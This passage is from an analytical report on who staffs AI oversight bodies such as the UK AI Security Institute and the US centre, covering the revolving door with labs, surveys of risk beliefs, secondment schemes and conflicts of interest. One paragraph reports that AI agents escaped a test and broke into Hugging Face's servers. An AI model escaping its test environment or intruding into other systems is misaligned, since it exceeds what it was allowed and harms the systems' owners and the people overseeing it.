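Some of those who leave one oversight body join another. Transformer found from LinkedIn posts that at least two members of the EU office moved to AISI in 2025. Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved from AISI to the EU safety unit. A turnover figure for either office would count these moves as losses, but all three people still worked in oversight. Better pay and research conditions may have drawn the two to London, but this is only a guess, because there are so few cases and no account of their reasons.

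Irving also left AISI, but not for a lab. He wrote that he was moving back to the San Francisco area for family reasons, would start a nonprofit for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and would keep advising AISI. Yarin Gal, a research director, has also left. AISI's careers page listed no open technical jobs in November 2026, so a shortage of willing applicants may not have limited its size then.

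The institute has changed directors twice in about a year. In 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete took over (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). De Zoete had founded a technology company, advised the government on AI and helped to set up AISI. AISI competes for such leaders partly with other government bodies, and in that competition a pay gap with the labs matters less.

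Other officials have gone to AI labs. The most relevant case is Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, who now works at Anthropic. The Daily Beast lists her among several former Biden administration officials there. Her move doesn't show that she was lenient towards Anthropic in office, for the same reasons that a patent examiner's later job doesn't prove the examiner favoured anyone.

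The largest count of such moves comes from the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that wants future Democratic administrations to keep people from the AI industry out of senior posts. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior officials when it began on 3 August. Nine days later the total had passed 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta, according to the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026).

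These figures are useful as a list of names, but they can't be used to estimate how likely an AI safety official is to join a lab. Most of the people listed did other work, such as diplomacy, defence or industrial policy. The group also counts chip makers, lobbyists, consultants and investors as part of the AI industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together account for fewer than half of the names.

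The Revolving Door Project searched specifically for former officials who now work in the industry, so its tracker doesn't show what share of officials made the move. If 1,000 officials could have appeared in the tracker, 100 moves would be 10%, but if 4,000 could have, it would be 2.5%. The group accepts that some senior civil servants might have stayed in government if the Trump administration's cuts had not pushed them out.

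Pirate Wires, a media company, instead traced 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy. It found that most of the leading figures had gone to universities and think tanks, while some had joined the AI industry. The sample is small, and probably few of these people had tested models. But a list that starts with officials can include those who never joined a lab, and it gives a very different impression of where officials usually go.

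In October 2026, the think tank Brookings published a study that also started from officials, in this case 27 former chief AI officers, who manage a federal agency's own use of AI. *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* concludes that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers and seldom redirected them. If so, their later jobs mainly reflect the backgrounds they brought to the role, which is consistent with a selection effect. However, chief AI officers aren't safety regulators. They often buy from AI companies and don't have to decide whether a new model is dangerous, so labs may value their experience for different reasons.

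A useful study of AI oversight would record where everyone who joined an oversight body in a given year was five years later. It would distinguish between moves to another oversight body, a nonprofit, a university and a lab. Lucca and colleagues used online CVs to do something similar for bank regulators, but AI oversight bodies are too new to provide the same kind of record.

### Political direction at the American centre

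In July 2026 Chris Fall resigned as director of CAISSI after about three months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported that this left the centre without a permanent head while Washington was reconsidering how to oversee the most advanced models. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported that nobody gave a reason for his departure. He may have had a better offer, disagreed with a policy or been under pressure to go. His resignation counts as self-selection only if he chose it freely, and his predecessor's dismissal in April does not count.

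By November the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director. In October the administration had planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre six months earlier. A White House official blamed the change on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

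ABC News reported that the centre's critics fear political interference, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. The new reporting line can change what the centre investigates and publishes even if its staff and their views stay the same.

Political direction may also change who works at the centre. Evaluators who value independence could resign, and people who want influence in the White House could apply. ABC News reported that the centre had lost staff, but not who they were or why they left. Exit interviews would help show whether the new arrangement had driven people away, if someone outside the centre's chain of command conducted them.

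## What lab staff and oversight staff believe about AI risk

The best way to find out whether oversight bodies attract unusually worried people would be to ask their staff and lab staff the same questions about AI risk. No such survey has come to light. Researchers have instead surveyed the employees of one lab, the general public and AI researchers as a whole.

### Expecting powerful AI and fearing it

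The nearest thing to a matched comparison comes from Anthropic. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 1,334 of the company's staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

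The survey covered what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and whether people who lose their jobs will find others. The answers don't measure fear, because someone who expects AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may welcome the prospect or dread it.

The two beliefs are easier to keep apart in symbols. Let $A$ be the arrival of very powerful AI by some date and $C$ a catastrophe that it causes. Then

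$$P(C) = P(A) \times P(C \mid A)$$

Suppose a lab engineer thinks powerful AI is 90% likely and would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while an official thinks it is 45% likely and would have a 20% chance of causing one. Both put the overall risk at 9%. If a breakthrough then convinces them both that powerful AI is certain, the engineer's estimate rises to 10% and the official's to 20%. A survey measuring only the overall risk would find no gap before the breakthrough and a large one afterwards, even though neither had changed their mind about how dangerous powerful AI would be.

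The Anthropic figures have some weaknesses even as a measure of expectations. The staff poll was internal and unweighted, while the public sample came from an online panel that people choose to join, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research. The public could also answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The analysis left those answers out. Staff could skip a question but couldn't answer "don't know". Counting the public's "don't know" answers as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public figure from 39% to between 31% and 34%, so this difference in method doesn't explain the gap.

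Sacher and colleagues think the two groups differ mainly in their experience of what AI can do. On that view, the gap comes from the job, since Anthropic's staff build and use the most advanced models every day. But people who expect rapid progress also have more reason to apply to Anthropic. A poll taken once, after employees have joined, can't separate these explanations.

### What surveys of AI researchers can add

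Surveys of researchers do ask about danger, though the answers vary a great deal with the question. One by the research group AI Impacts went to thousands of authors at a leading machine learning conference. Roughly 40% of those who responded saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.)

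A University College London survey of more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 found much less concern. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought them about equal, and 9% saw more risks. The survey also included an open question about what worried researchers most. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that existential threats were not the main worry for most of them.

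The two results are compatible. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% may still name disinformation as her main worry because it is already happening. If a study of self-selection compared lab employees' answers to one of these questions with officials' answers to the other, the wording alone could produce a large gap between two groups with identical beliefs.

Enthusiasm for AI is a poor guide to whether someone wants stricter rules. In 2024 surveys by the Pew Research Center, 47% of 1,013 AI experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI, compared with 11% of 5,410 US adults, eWeek reported. Yet both groups worried more about too little government regulation than too much, according to Pew's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*.

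Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree about AI risk. They fell into two broad camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

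Reading the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them. If reading causes the worry, an oversight body would end up with worried evaluators no matter whom it hired, because evaluators need to know these arguments to do their work.

The results of all these surveys also depend on who replies. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees are worried about catastrophe, and 60% of the worried employees answer a survey but only 30% of the others do. The survey gets 180 replies from worried employees and 210 from the others, which makes 46% of the staff appear worried when the true figure is 30%. Readers could not detect this bias from the 39% response rate alone.

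### How worry sorts people inside labs

Many lab employees worry about AI risk. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,171 signatures. They warn of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of development. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic signed the statement. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff at Google and Meta also signed.

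A petition counts only the people who signed, so it can't show what share of lab staff are worried. Signing also carried different risks at different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the statement, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published his objections to the thinking behind it on the same day, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网. Meta's chief scientist signed anyway. A signature from Meta is probably better evidence of the signer's own beliefs than one from a company that endorsed the statement.

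Engineers who fear a catastrophe might join a lab to make its models safer, join and later leave in protest, or never apply. Those who join to work on safety are concentrated in particular teams, so a simple comparison of officials with lab staff can mislead. In an invented example, a lab has 100 safety researchers, 80% of whom are worried, and 900 other employees, 30% of whom are worried, so 35% of all its staff are worried. If 70% of an oversight body's staff are worried, they are twice as likely to be worried as lab employees in general but less likely than the lab's safety researchers, who do the most similar work. A useful survey would have to compare people in the same role, such as testers at labs and at oversight bodies.

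Departures are easier to observe because some people who leave explain why. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team in the autumn of 2026 and published an essay about it. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, quote him as saying that his former colleagues are smart and hard-working but that the company is "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". In the same week, they linked to an appeal by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, for people who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies.

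If many people took Bengio's advice and left the labs, the remaining staff would be less worried on average, and the gap between their views and those of oversight staff would grow even if no one in government changed their mind. Whether oversight bodies gained anything would depend on where the leavers went. Many might prefer a university or a nonprofit, or the nationality and vetting rules might keep them out of government posts.

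OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers at about the same time is harder to interpret. In an open letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni deny leaking information to the press and argue that they kept to the company's norms when they worked with outside organisations. They also worry that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak.

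OpenAI rejects this account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak replied that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation investigating the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI gave few details publicly, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

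The dismissals may affect who chooses to stay or apply. If Korbak and colleagues are right about the fear inside OpenAI, employees worried about AI risk now have more reason to leave, and outsiders who share that worry have less reason to apply. If OpenAI is right, worried employees who follow the rules have nothing to fear, though they may not believe it. Three dismissals and one resignation are too few to estimate how often worried people leave or decide not to apply.

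Wang's career also shows that a survey classifying people by their current employer could miss movement between labs and government. She interned at OpenAI in 2019, later led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. A survey in 2024 might have counted her as an official, and one in the summer of 2026 would have counted her as lab staff, but by October she was neither. Her views about AI may have stayed the same throughout.

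A survey of current lab and oversight staff would miss people who never applied for either kind of job. An engineer who thinks building powerful AI is wrong may turn down recruiters for years without publicly explaining why. Another may think the danger is exaggerated and oversight is a waste of time.

### Are oversight bodies too worried, or too close to the labs?

Some critics say oversight bodies hire people who are unusually afraid of catastrophe. Others say the bodies hire too many people from the labs, who bring the industry's assumptions with them. Both complaints can apply to the same official, and Paul Christiano is the best-known example.

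In March 2024, VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that NIST staff were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment to the new US AI Safety Institute. The staff reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members prioritize AI risk. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks.

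The government went ahead in April and appointed Christiano head of AI safety. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the institute needed the country's top talent, and the announcement described his technical record. He had pioneered a method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers while at OpenAI, then founded a nonprofit that researched how to keep AI in line with human interests. Some critics considered him too frightened of AI, but he also had close ties to two of the companies that build it, through his work at OpenAI and his time as a trustee of the body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

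Christiano had published his estimates of AI risk in a 2023 blog post. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%.

The critics were right that an official's prior beliefs can matter even if she is honest and competent. Suppose two evaluators see a test result that is four times as likely if a model is dangerous as if it is safe. Before the test, one thought there was a 5% chance that the model was dangerous, and the other thought there was a 40% chance. After it, the first should think the chance is about 17%, and the second about 73%. They could make opposite recommendations without either having made a mistake.

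But this argument is about the conclusions evaluators draw more than about their testing. Nothing in the dispute over Christiano's appointment showed that he had misread a test. If evaluators report the result and how strongly it indicates danger, ministers can combine it with their own beliefs or ask people who disagree. They can't do this if the office publishes only a verdict.

Whether a regulator counts as "unusually worried" also depends on the comparison group. One who fears losing control of AI may seem extreme compared with the researchers in the University College London survey, but not with the lab leaders who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Geoffrey Irving's impression that his AISI colleagues all took AI seriously doesn't show how worried they were, because taking AI seriously could mean expecting it to be powerful, thinking it dangerous, or both.

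Uniform views among AI safety staff may be a bigger problem than their worry about AI risk. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, whom Hashim and Irwin quote, complained that too much of the AI safety community shares "correlated views", reads the same things and therefore makes the same errors. If three evaluators each have a 20% chance of overlooking a fault, all three will overlook it less than 1% of the time when their blind spots are unrelated, but 20% of the time when they think exactly alike.

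The same calculation applies to an office full of former lab employees. They might share Irving's former belief that technical research was better done at a lab. They might also share beliefs that could affect oversight more directly, such as that voluntary testing works well enough or that a lab's account of its own safeguards is usually reliable. No survey has measured how common these beliefs are among officials or whether former lab staff hold them more often.

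Judging by the Anthropic survey, a former employee who kept the expectations typical of its staff would expect much faster AI progress than the public does. An oversight body that hired many such people would probably prepare for dangerous capabilities earlier. That could be a great advantage if the labs are right about the pace, and it is hardly what critics usually mean by industry bias. But the expectation of fast progress might become that kind of bias if these officials concluded that the models were coming whatever the government did and that there was little point in trying to delay them.

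### A survey that would settle the question

In a good survey, researchers would ask applicants to oversight bodies and labs the same questions before they took a job, including people who applied to both. They would repeat the questions after one and two years, and would need to include people who had since changed jobs. It would also help to survey some machine learning students, because a few of them will never apply to either kind of employer.

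Each sorting point then has its own comparison:

| Whose answers to compare | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Students who apply to an oversight body, to a lab, or to neither | Beliefs affect where people apply |
| Applicants who get an offer and those who don't | Interviewers favour certain beliefs |
| People who accept an oversight job and those who turn it down | Beliefs affect who takes the lower pay |
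| Leavers and stayers, using their answers from before they started | Beliefs affect who stays |

Repeating the questions would show whether the job changes how worried people are. Suppose that recruits to an oversight body average 60 on a 100-point scale of worry before they start and 70 two years later, while recruits to labs go from 50 to 56. The jobs can't have caused the initial 10-point gap, because nobody had started yet. The gap then grows to 14 points, and the jobs may account for the extra four. Much of the rise in both groups could come from events that everyone read about, such as the Hugging Face incident. This reasoning assumes that the same news affects both groups equally and that the researchers question the same people each time.

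The questions should measure expectations, fear and stance separately. For expectations, researchers could reuse Anthropic's question about a Nobel-level discovery, which 1,334 lab employees have already answered. For fear, they could ask how likely a catastrophe would be if powerful AI arrived, and define catastrophe exactly, since Christiano's two estimates show how much the definition matters. For stance, they could describe a model with ambiguous test results and ask whether the government should delay its release. They could also ask how much respondents trust a lab's own safety reports, which would test the complaint about industry assumptions. A standard measure of personal risk aversion would keep researchers from confusing caution about money with worry about AI.

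Small numbers are a serious difficulty. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $\delta$ points is roughly

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 25^2}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a 20-point gap would take about 25 people in each group, but detecting a 10-point gap would take 98, which is more than AISI's entire technical staff in 2025. Researchers would probably have to combine recruits from several oversight bodies or several years. The European AI Office's roughly 40 posts for 2027 would be a good place to start, because many more people are likely to apply than the office can hire.

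Respondents would also have to trust the researchers. An applicant to an oversight body might exaggerate her worry if she thought it would get her the job, and a lab employee who had followed the OpenAI dismissals might understate his. In a team of ten, a person's age and former employer could identify them. A university could run the survey, withhold individual answers from all employers, and publish results only for large groups. The labs and oversight bodies would need to do little more than pass on the invitation.

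## Temporary exchanges between industry and government

Some engineers who would never leave a lab permanently might agree to spend two years in government. They can do so through a fellowship, a leave of absence, or a secondment, in which their employer temporarily posts them to another organisation.

A shorter stay costs an engineer less in lost salary. With the earlier figures of 300 a year at a lab and 100 at an oversight body, she gives up 400 over two years and 2,000 over ten. But a shorter stay also gives her less time to do whatever attracted her to the work. If she values each year of public service at 150, she loses 50 a year and should refuse both the two-year and the ten-year offer, while if she values it at 250, she gains 50 a year and should accept both.

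People who get most of what they want from government work early on may accept a short posting but refuse a permanent one. Suppose an engineer is curious about oversight and feels she ought to contribute, so she values her first two years at 500 in total and each later year at 100. If each year costs her 200, a two-year posting leaves her 100 better off. Ten years would be worth 1,300 to her but cost 2,000, so she would turn down a permanent post.

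A guaranteed job to go back to makes the posting even more attractive, especially to someone who dislikes career risk. Shares that the lab granted her earlier have the same effect if she keeps receiving them while on leave. If they make up 180 of the 300 a year she earns at the lab, she gives up only 20 a year by taking the posting, so she needs to value public service at only 20 a year to accept, instead of 200. Such an exchange should draw skilled people who would refuse a permanent post, but the pay cut no longer filters out those who care little about public service.

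### Who pays and what people go back to

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 created the oldest of the main American schemes, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits. The US Tech Force, which the Trump administration launched in December 2025, recruits technologists for about two years. The nonprofits TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service place technical specialists in Washington.

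| Scheme | Who pays | Who directs the work | What the person goes back to |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPA posting | The home organisation, though the agency may reimburse some or all of the cost | The federal agency | The same job at the home organisation |
| Tech Force, managers from companies | The government pays a salary, and shares granted earlier can keep arriving | The federal agency | The company, after unpaid leave |
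| Tech Force, early-career recruits | The government | The federal agency | The job market, with help from partner companies |
| TechCongress and Horizon fellowships | The nonprofit, with donors' money | The host office | Usually no guaranteed job |
| UK secondment | Usually the home employer, which the department may reimburse | The government department | The home employer |
| EU seconded national expert | The home employer pays the salary and the Commission adds an allowance | The European Commission | Usually a national civil service |

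None of these schemes exists mainly to staff AI oversight bodies. A TechCongress fellow works for a member of Congress or a committee, so the fellow may draft an AI bill but won't test a model. Horizon also places people in federal agencies, which can bring them closer to oversight. The EU's scheme takes most of its experts from national administrations, so a French or Dutch official who knows AI fits it better than a lab engineer does. British departments can borrow people from companies, so the AI Security Institute could take an engineer on loan from a lab.

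Federal agencies can't use the IPA to bring in lab employees because the Act excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is, as the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). They could still bring in a university researcher or an evaluator at a nonprofit. CAISI also takes guest researchers, but according to NIST, neither its team for assessing the most advanced models nor its team for partnerships with labs was hiring at the end of September 2026.

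### The US Tech Force

The Tech Force comes closest of any scheme to putting lab employees inside government. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that about 500 engineers were at work in November 2026, half the goal for the first cohort. Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. Only ten recruits had started by May that year, although agencies had hired about 200. A Department of Energy official blamed the delay on lengthy onboarding, even though the scheme was designed to get around slow federal hiring.

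Most Tech Force recruits are early in their careers. *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reported that the scheme also planned to bring in more than 100 managers from over 20 companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. The recruits and managers modernise government technology, which includes deploying AI. No Tech Force placement at CAISI is publicly known, so for AI oversight the scheme is more a precedent than a source of staff.

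Partner companies nominate their own employees for temporary government service, according to the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Under one leave policy that OPM described to government lawyers, an employee needs two years at the company and a strong performance record to qualify. That should keep out weak candidates, but nomination also gives the company a say in who serves. If an AI oversight body recruited this way, a lab might well pass over the employees who criticize it most openly, who could at least apply if the post were publicly advertised.

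The early-career recruits have a different reason to think about industry, because partner companies have promised to help create paths into private jobs for people who finish their two years. *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest*, a complaint by the ethics watchdog CREW, quotes a description of the scheme as "a recruiting platform post-employment". A recruit who expects a partner company to hire her has the same mixed incentives as any official who hopes for an industry job, although in her case the government introduced her to the employer.

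Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, defends movement between industry and government as a way to reach the 98% of American workers who are not in federal service. He calls the choice between a public career and a private one "a false dichotomy". The argument is strongest for people like an engineer who wants to spend two years in government rather than ten. It is a weaker defence of the policy as a whole, because the same administration pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of government in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW. Many of them had presumably accepted government pay without a company to return to.

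### What reviews of exchange schemes have found

Evaluations of the IPA mostly cover how agencies run it, with little on what the borrowed staff achieve. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) covered four large agencies from 2016 to 2020. At each agency, borrowed staff made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce, and fewer than 100 people began a posting each year.

Officials at all four agencies told GAO that the scheme had brought in technical skills they otherwise had trouble getting, particularly those of leaders in a field. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, borrowed someone to manage AI programmes, and its officials credited one of the resulting projects with major advances in voice recognition. They also said that academics liked working on a big federal project without giving up tenure, as one would expect from the example of the two-year engineer. These accounts come from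 people who chose to use the scheme, and GAO didn't compare the borrowed staff with permanent employees.

The agencies mostly filled postings through people they already knew, without a public announcement. This is fast, and a manager who has worked with someone for years knows more about that person's skill than an interview panel does. But like AISI's hiring without open competition, it risks producing a like-minded team.

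GAO found that agencies disagreed about how much authority to give people on loan. NASA let them manage its staff and review their performance. The General Services Administration, which runs federal buildings and purchasing, didn't let them supervise anyone. OPM's written guidance allowed them to supervise, but its officials usually advised against letting them review performance. This authority would matter a good deal at an AI oversight body, because a team leader on loan from a lab could influence colleagues' careers as well as the tests.

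Little is known about whether participants stay in government. Federal employees who go out on an IPA posting must afterwards serve the government for as long as they were away, but people who come in have no such duty. OPM doesn't know how many people take part. A count was available in the 1980s, when GAO's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970* (1989) reported 3,996 agreements at 36 agencies over five years. When GAO recommended in 2022 that OPM collect complete data, OPM disagreed. In 2018, GAO made a similar recommendation that the National Science Foundation, which relies on visiting scientists, evaluate what they contributed. The foundation had not fully acted on it by May 2021.

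Newer schemes can't fill the gap yet. The Tech Force's first recruits started in 2026, so few of their two-year terms will end before 2028. The US Digital Corps, a fellowship for young technologists, graduated its largest class in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*), but class size doesn't show how many fellows stayed in government.

A bill in the House of Representatives would give federal technology fellows a faster route into permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). This would add a stage of selection that ordinary recruitment lacks. A fellow who came for two years out of curiosity could discover that she liked the work, and her managers would have seen her do it before offering her a permanent job.

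### German regulators who sat on company boards

The best evidence on what happens when someone belongs to a regulator and a company at once comes from German accounting. Until the end of 2021, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) checked whether listed companies followed accounting standards. Unusually, it let its senior regulators sit on the boards of such companies while in office. *Does Industry Employment of Active Regulators Weaken Oversight?* (Heese, 2022) examines how the panel treated a company after one of the panel's regulators joined its board.

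Researchers who study the revolving door usually have to infer what an official hoped for from a job she took later. In this case, the official held the job while she was regulating, so researchers don't have to guess what she expected.

Heese found that companies were less likely to face enforcement after they had appointed an active regulator. On its own, that could be good news. A regulator on the board might have taught the company to keep better accounts, leaving the panel with less to punish. So the study also looked at three signs of the quality of the accounts, and all of them got worse:

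- Companies were more likely to receive a qualified audit opinion, in which the auditor approves the accounts only with reservations.
- They were more likely to have an F-score above one. The F-score is a company's estimated probability of having manipulated its accounts, divided by the average probability. If the average is 0.5% and a company's own figure is 1%, its score is 2.
- They reported higher abnormal accruals of the kind that raise profits. An accrual is income or a cost that a company records before the cash moves, and it is abnormal if the company's business doesn't explain it. Managers can use accruals to make a poor year look better.

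Better compliance does not easily explain the lower enforcement, because the accounts were also worse. Heese concludes that such board seats can create conflicts of interest that weaken oversight.

However, the companies chose whom to appoint and when. A company that already planned questionable accounting might have invited a regulator onto its board for protection, in which case the appointment didn't cause the bad accounting. Oversight would still have failed, because the panel took action less often when it should have found more to object to.

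The results could also mean either that the regulator protected the company herself or that her colleagues were reluctant to pursue a company whose board included their boss. Keeping her out of the company's case would solve the first problem but might not help at all with the second. An AI oversight body with a few dozen evaluators, who all know which lab a colleague will return to, could have the second problem even if that colleague behaved perfectly.

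FREP banned its senior staff from taking new board seats in 2016. Its president, Edgar Ernst, joined the board of the retailer Metro a year later and argued that his employment contract predated the ban, according to AB magazine. He kept two other seats, to which the ban didn't apply. He resigned after the payments company Wirecard collapsed and critics attacked the panel for missing its fraud, according to City AM's *German accounting watchdog head to step down in wake of Wirecard scandal*. He was not reported to sit on Wirecard's board, so the panel's failure to catch the fraud isn't evidence about his conflicts of interest. In January 2022 BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, took over the panel's work.

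In a looser parallel from American banking, working bankers serve as directors of the regional Federal Reserve Banks. Adams found in *Good News for Some Banks* that a bank's share price rose by about 1% when one of its people was elected to such a board. Fed enforcement also appeared more moderate for banker directors. As when financial firms hired former regulators as executives, the rise in the share price doesn't show what investors expected to gain.

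A board seat is a stronger tie than a leave of absence, because a director owes duties to the company and works for it throughout, while an engineer on leave does no work for the lab. But the engineer's tie is still stronger than that of an official who left industry years ago. *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that work by the accounting researcher Sara Toynbee suggests regulators' favouritism towards a former employer fades over time. An engineer on a one-year posting has little time to lose her old loyalties, and she has good reason to keep them because she can return to the lab.

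### Shares, recusal and the way back

The legal argument over the Tech Force shows how such conflicts would arise at an AI oversight body. American law bars federal employees from receiving outside pay for their government work. Technology companies often pay partly in restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares in instalments as long as the employee stays. OPM asked whether people on leave from these companies could keep receiving them.

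The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concludes that employees on leave from a company can generally keep receiving its shares while they work in government. The test is whether the payment is intentionally and directly linked to the government service. In an example from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), a company awarded the shares in December 2024, before anyone had discussed a government posting, and delivered them quarterly over three years. Employees on other kinds of leave also received their shares. The company would therefore be paying for past work, not for the employee's work in government.

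That conclusion depends on several assumptions, most of which would be hard to meet at an AI oversight body. OPM asked the lawyers to assume that recruits would recuse themselves from any matter affecting their company. The recruits would work on separate technology projects and wouldn't make policy. The company was large, publicly traded and diversified, and the lawyers didn't consider the complications of shares in start-ups. They also noted that a company with an unusually strong relationship with one agency might be wise not to grant leave for work there, though the law wouldn't require this. That caution would apply to an AI lab and the body that tests its models, because their relationship is very strong.

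Recusal works well when a company's interests touch only a small part of an agency's work. An engineer from a chip maker can rebuild a pensions database without affecting her employer's share price. An engineer from an AI lab who joins an AI oversight body would have to avoid her own lab's models, but her other work would also involve conflicts. If she finds a serious fault in a rival's model, her lab may gain customers. If she helps to write a standard for safety tests, it will apply to her lab as well. A recusal rule broad enough to remove these conflicts would leave her with little to do.

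Even a small sum can matter. An evaluator on leave from a lab who is waiting for $1 million of its shares would lose $20,000 if a critical report lowered the company's value by 2%. Her job prospects there may influence her more than that loss. Ian Hogarth of the AI Security Institute could remove one conflict of interest by selling his stake in Anthropic, but an engineer who sold her shares would still have a conflict if she planned to return to her job at the lab.

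Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" at the time. Cynthia Brown, an ethics lawyer at CREW, asked why people better suited to the work can't leave their companies and join the government properly. Kupor's answer is that nearly anyone worth recruiting has deferred pay, and that making them forfeit it would be unworkable. *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he didn't rule out the risk of conflicts.

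Safeguards against conflicts of interest also affect who accepts a temporary government post. The main federal ethics laws apply to staff borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). These staff can't take part in matters that affect their finances, they may have to disclose their holdings, and they face limits on what they may do after leaving. Energy Department officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the limits after leaving had sometimes led candidates to decline. The rules also don't guarantee that agencies manage conflicts well. In 2017 the National Science Foundation's inspector general found that the agency needed better controls on conflicts of interest among its borrowed staff.

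One compromise would be to let lab employees keep their shares but restrict the work they do. A borrowed engineer could build testing tools, train permanent staff and explain how labs run their own evaluations, while people with no lab job to return to judged the models and wrote the conclusions. The government body would get much of her skill, and her attitudes would matter less. But she might find the work less attractive if she wanted to influence decisions.

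### Donors and the choice of fellows

Donor-funded fellowships avoid making a lab the fellow's employer, but critics worry about the donor's influence instead. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon was paying fellows in Senate offices and federal agencies that dealt with AI. Most of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Critics argued that the fellowships steered policymakers towards distant catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing.

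Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan, and host offices interview fellows before taking them. This is a real safeguard against a donor placing a particular person in a particular office, but a much weaker one against selection. In a hypothetical example, 200 people apply to a fellowship and 80 of them are very worried about AI. With no instruction from a donor, the programme accepts 20, of whom 16 are very worried. Host offices then freely choose ten of the 20 without asking about their views. On average, eight of the ten will be very worried, double the share among applicants.

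The fellows' views alone wouldn't prove that the programme had favoured anyone. People worried about AI may apply in greater numbers, or may know more about AI safety and do better in interviews. A survey of applicants like the one in the previous section could distinguish between these explanations, as long as the selectors never saw the answers. Funding from donors who disagree with each other, and selectors who don't depend on any of them, would help prevent favouritism.

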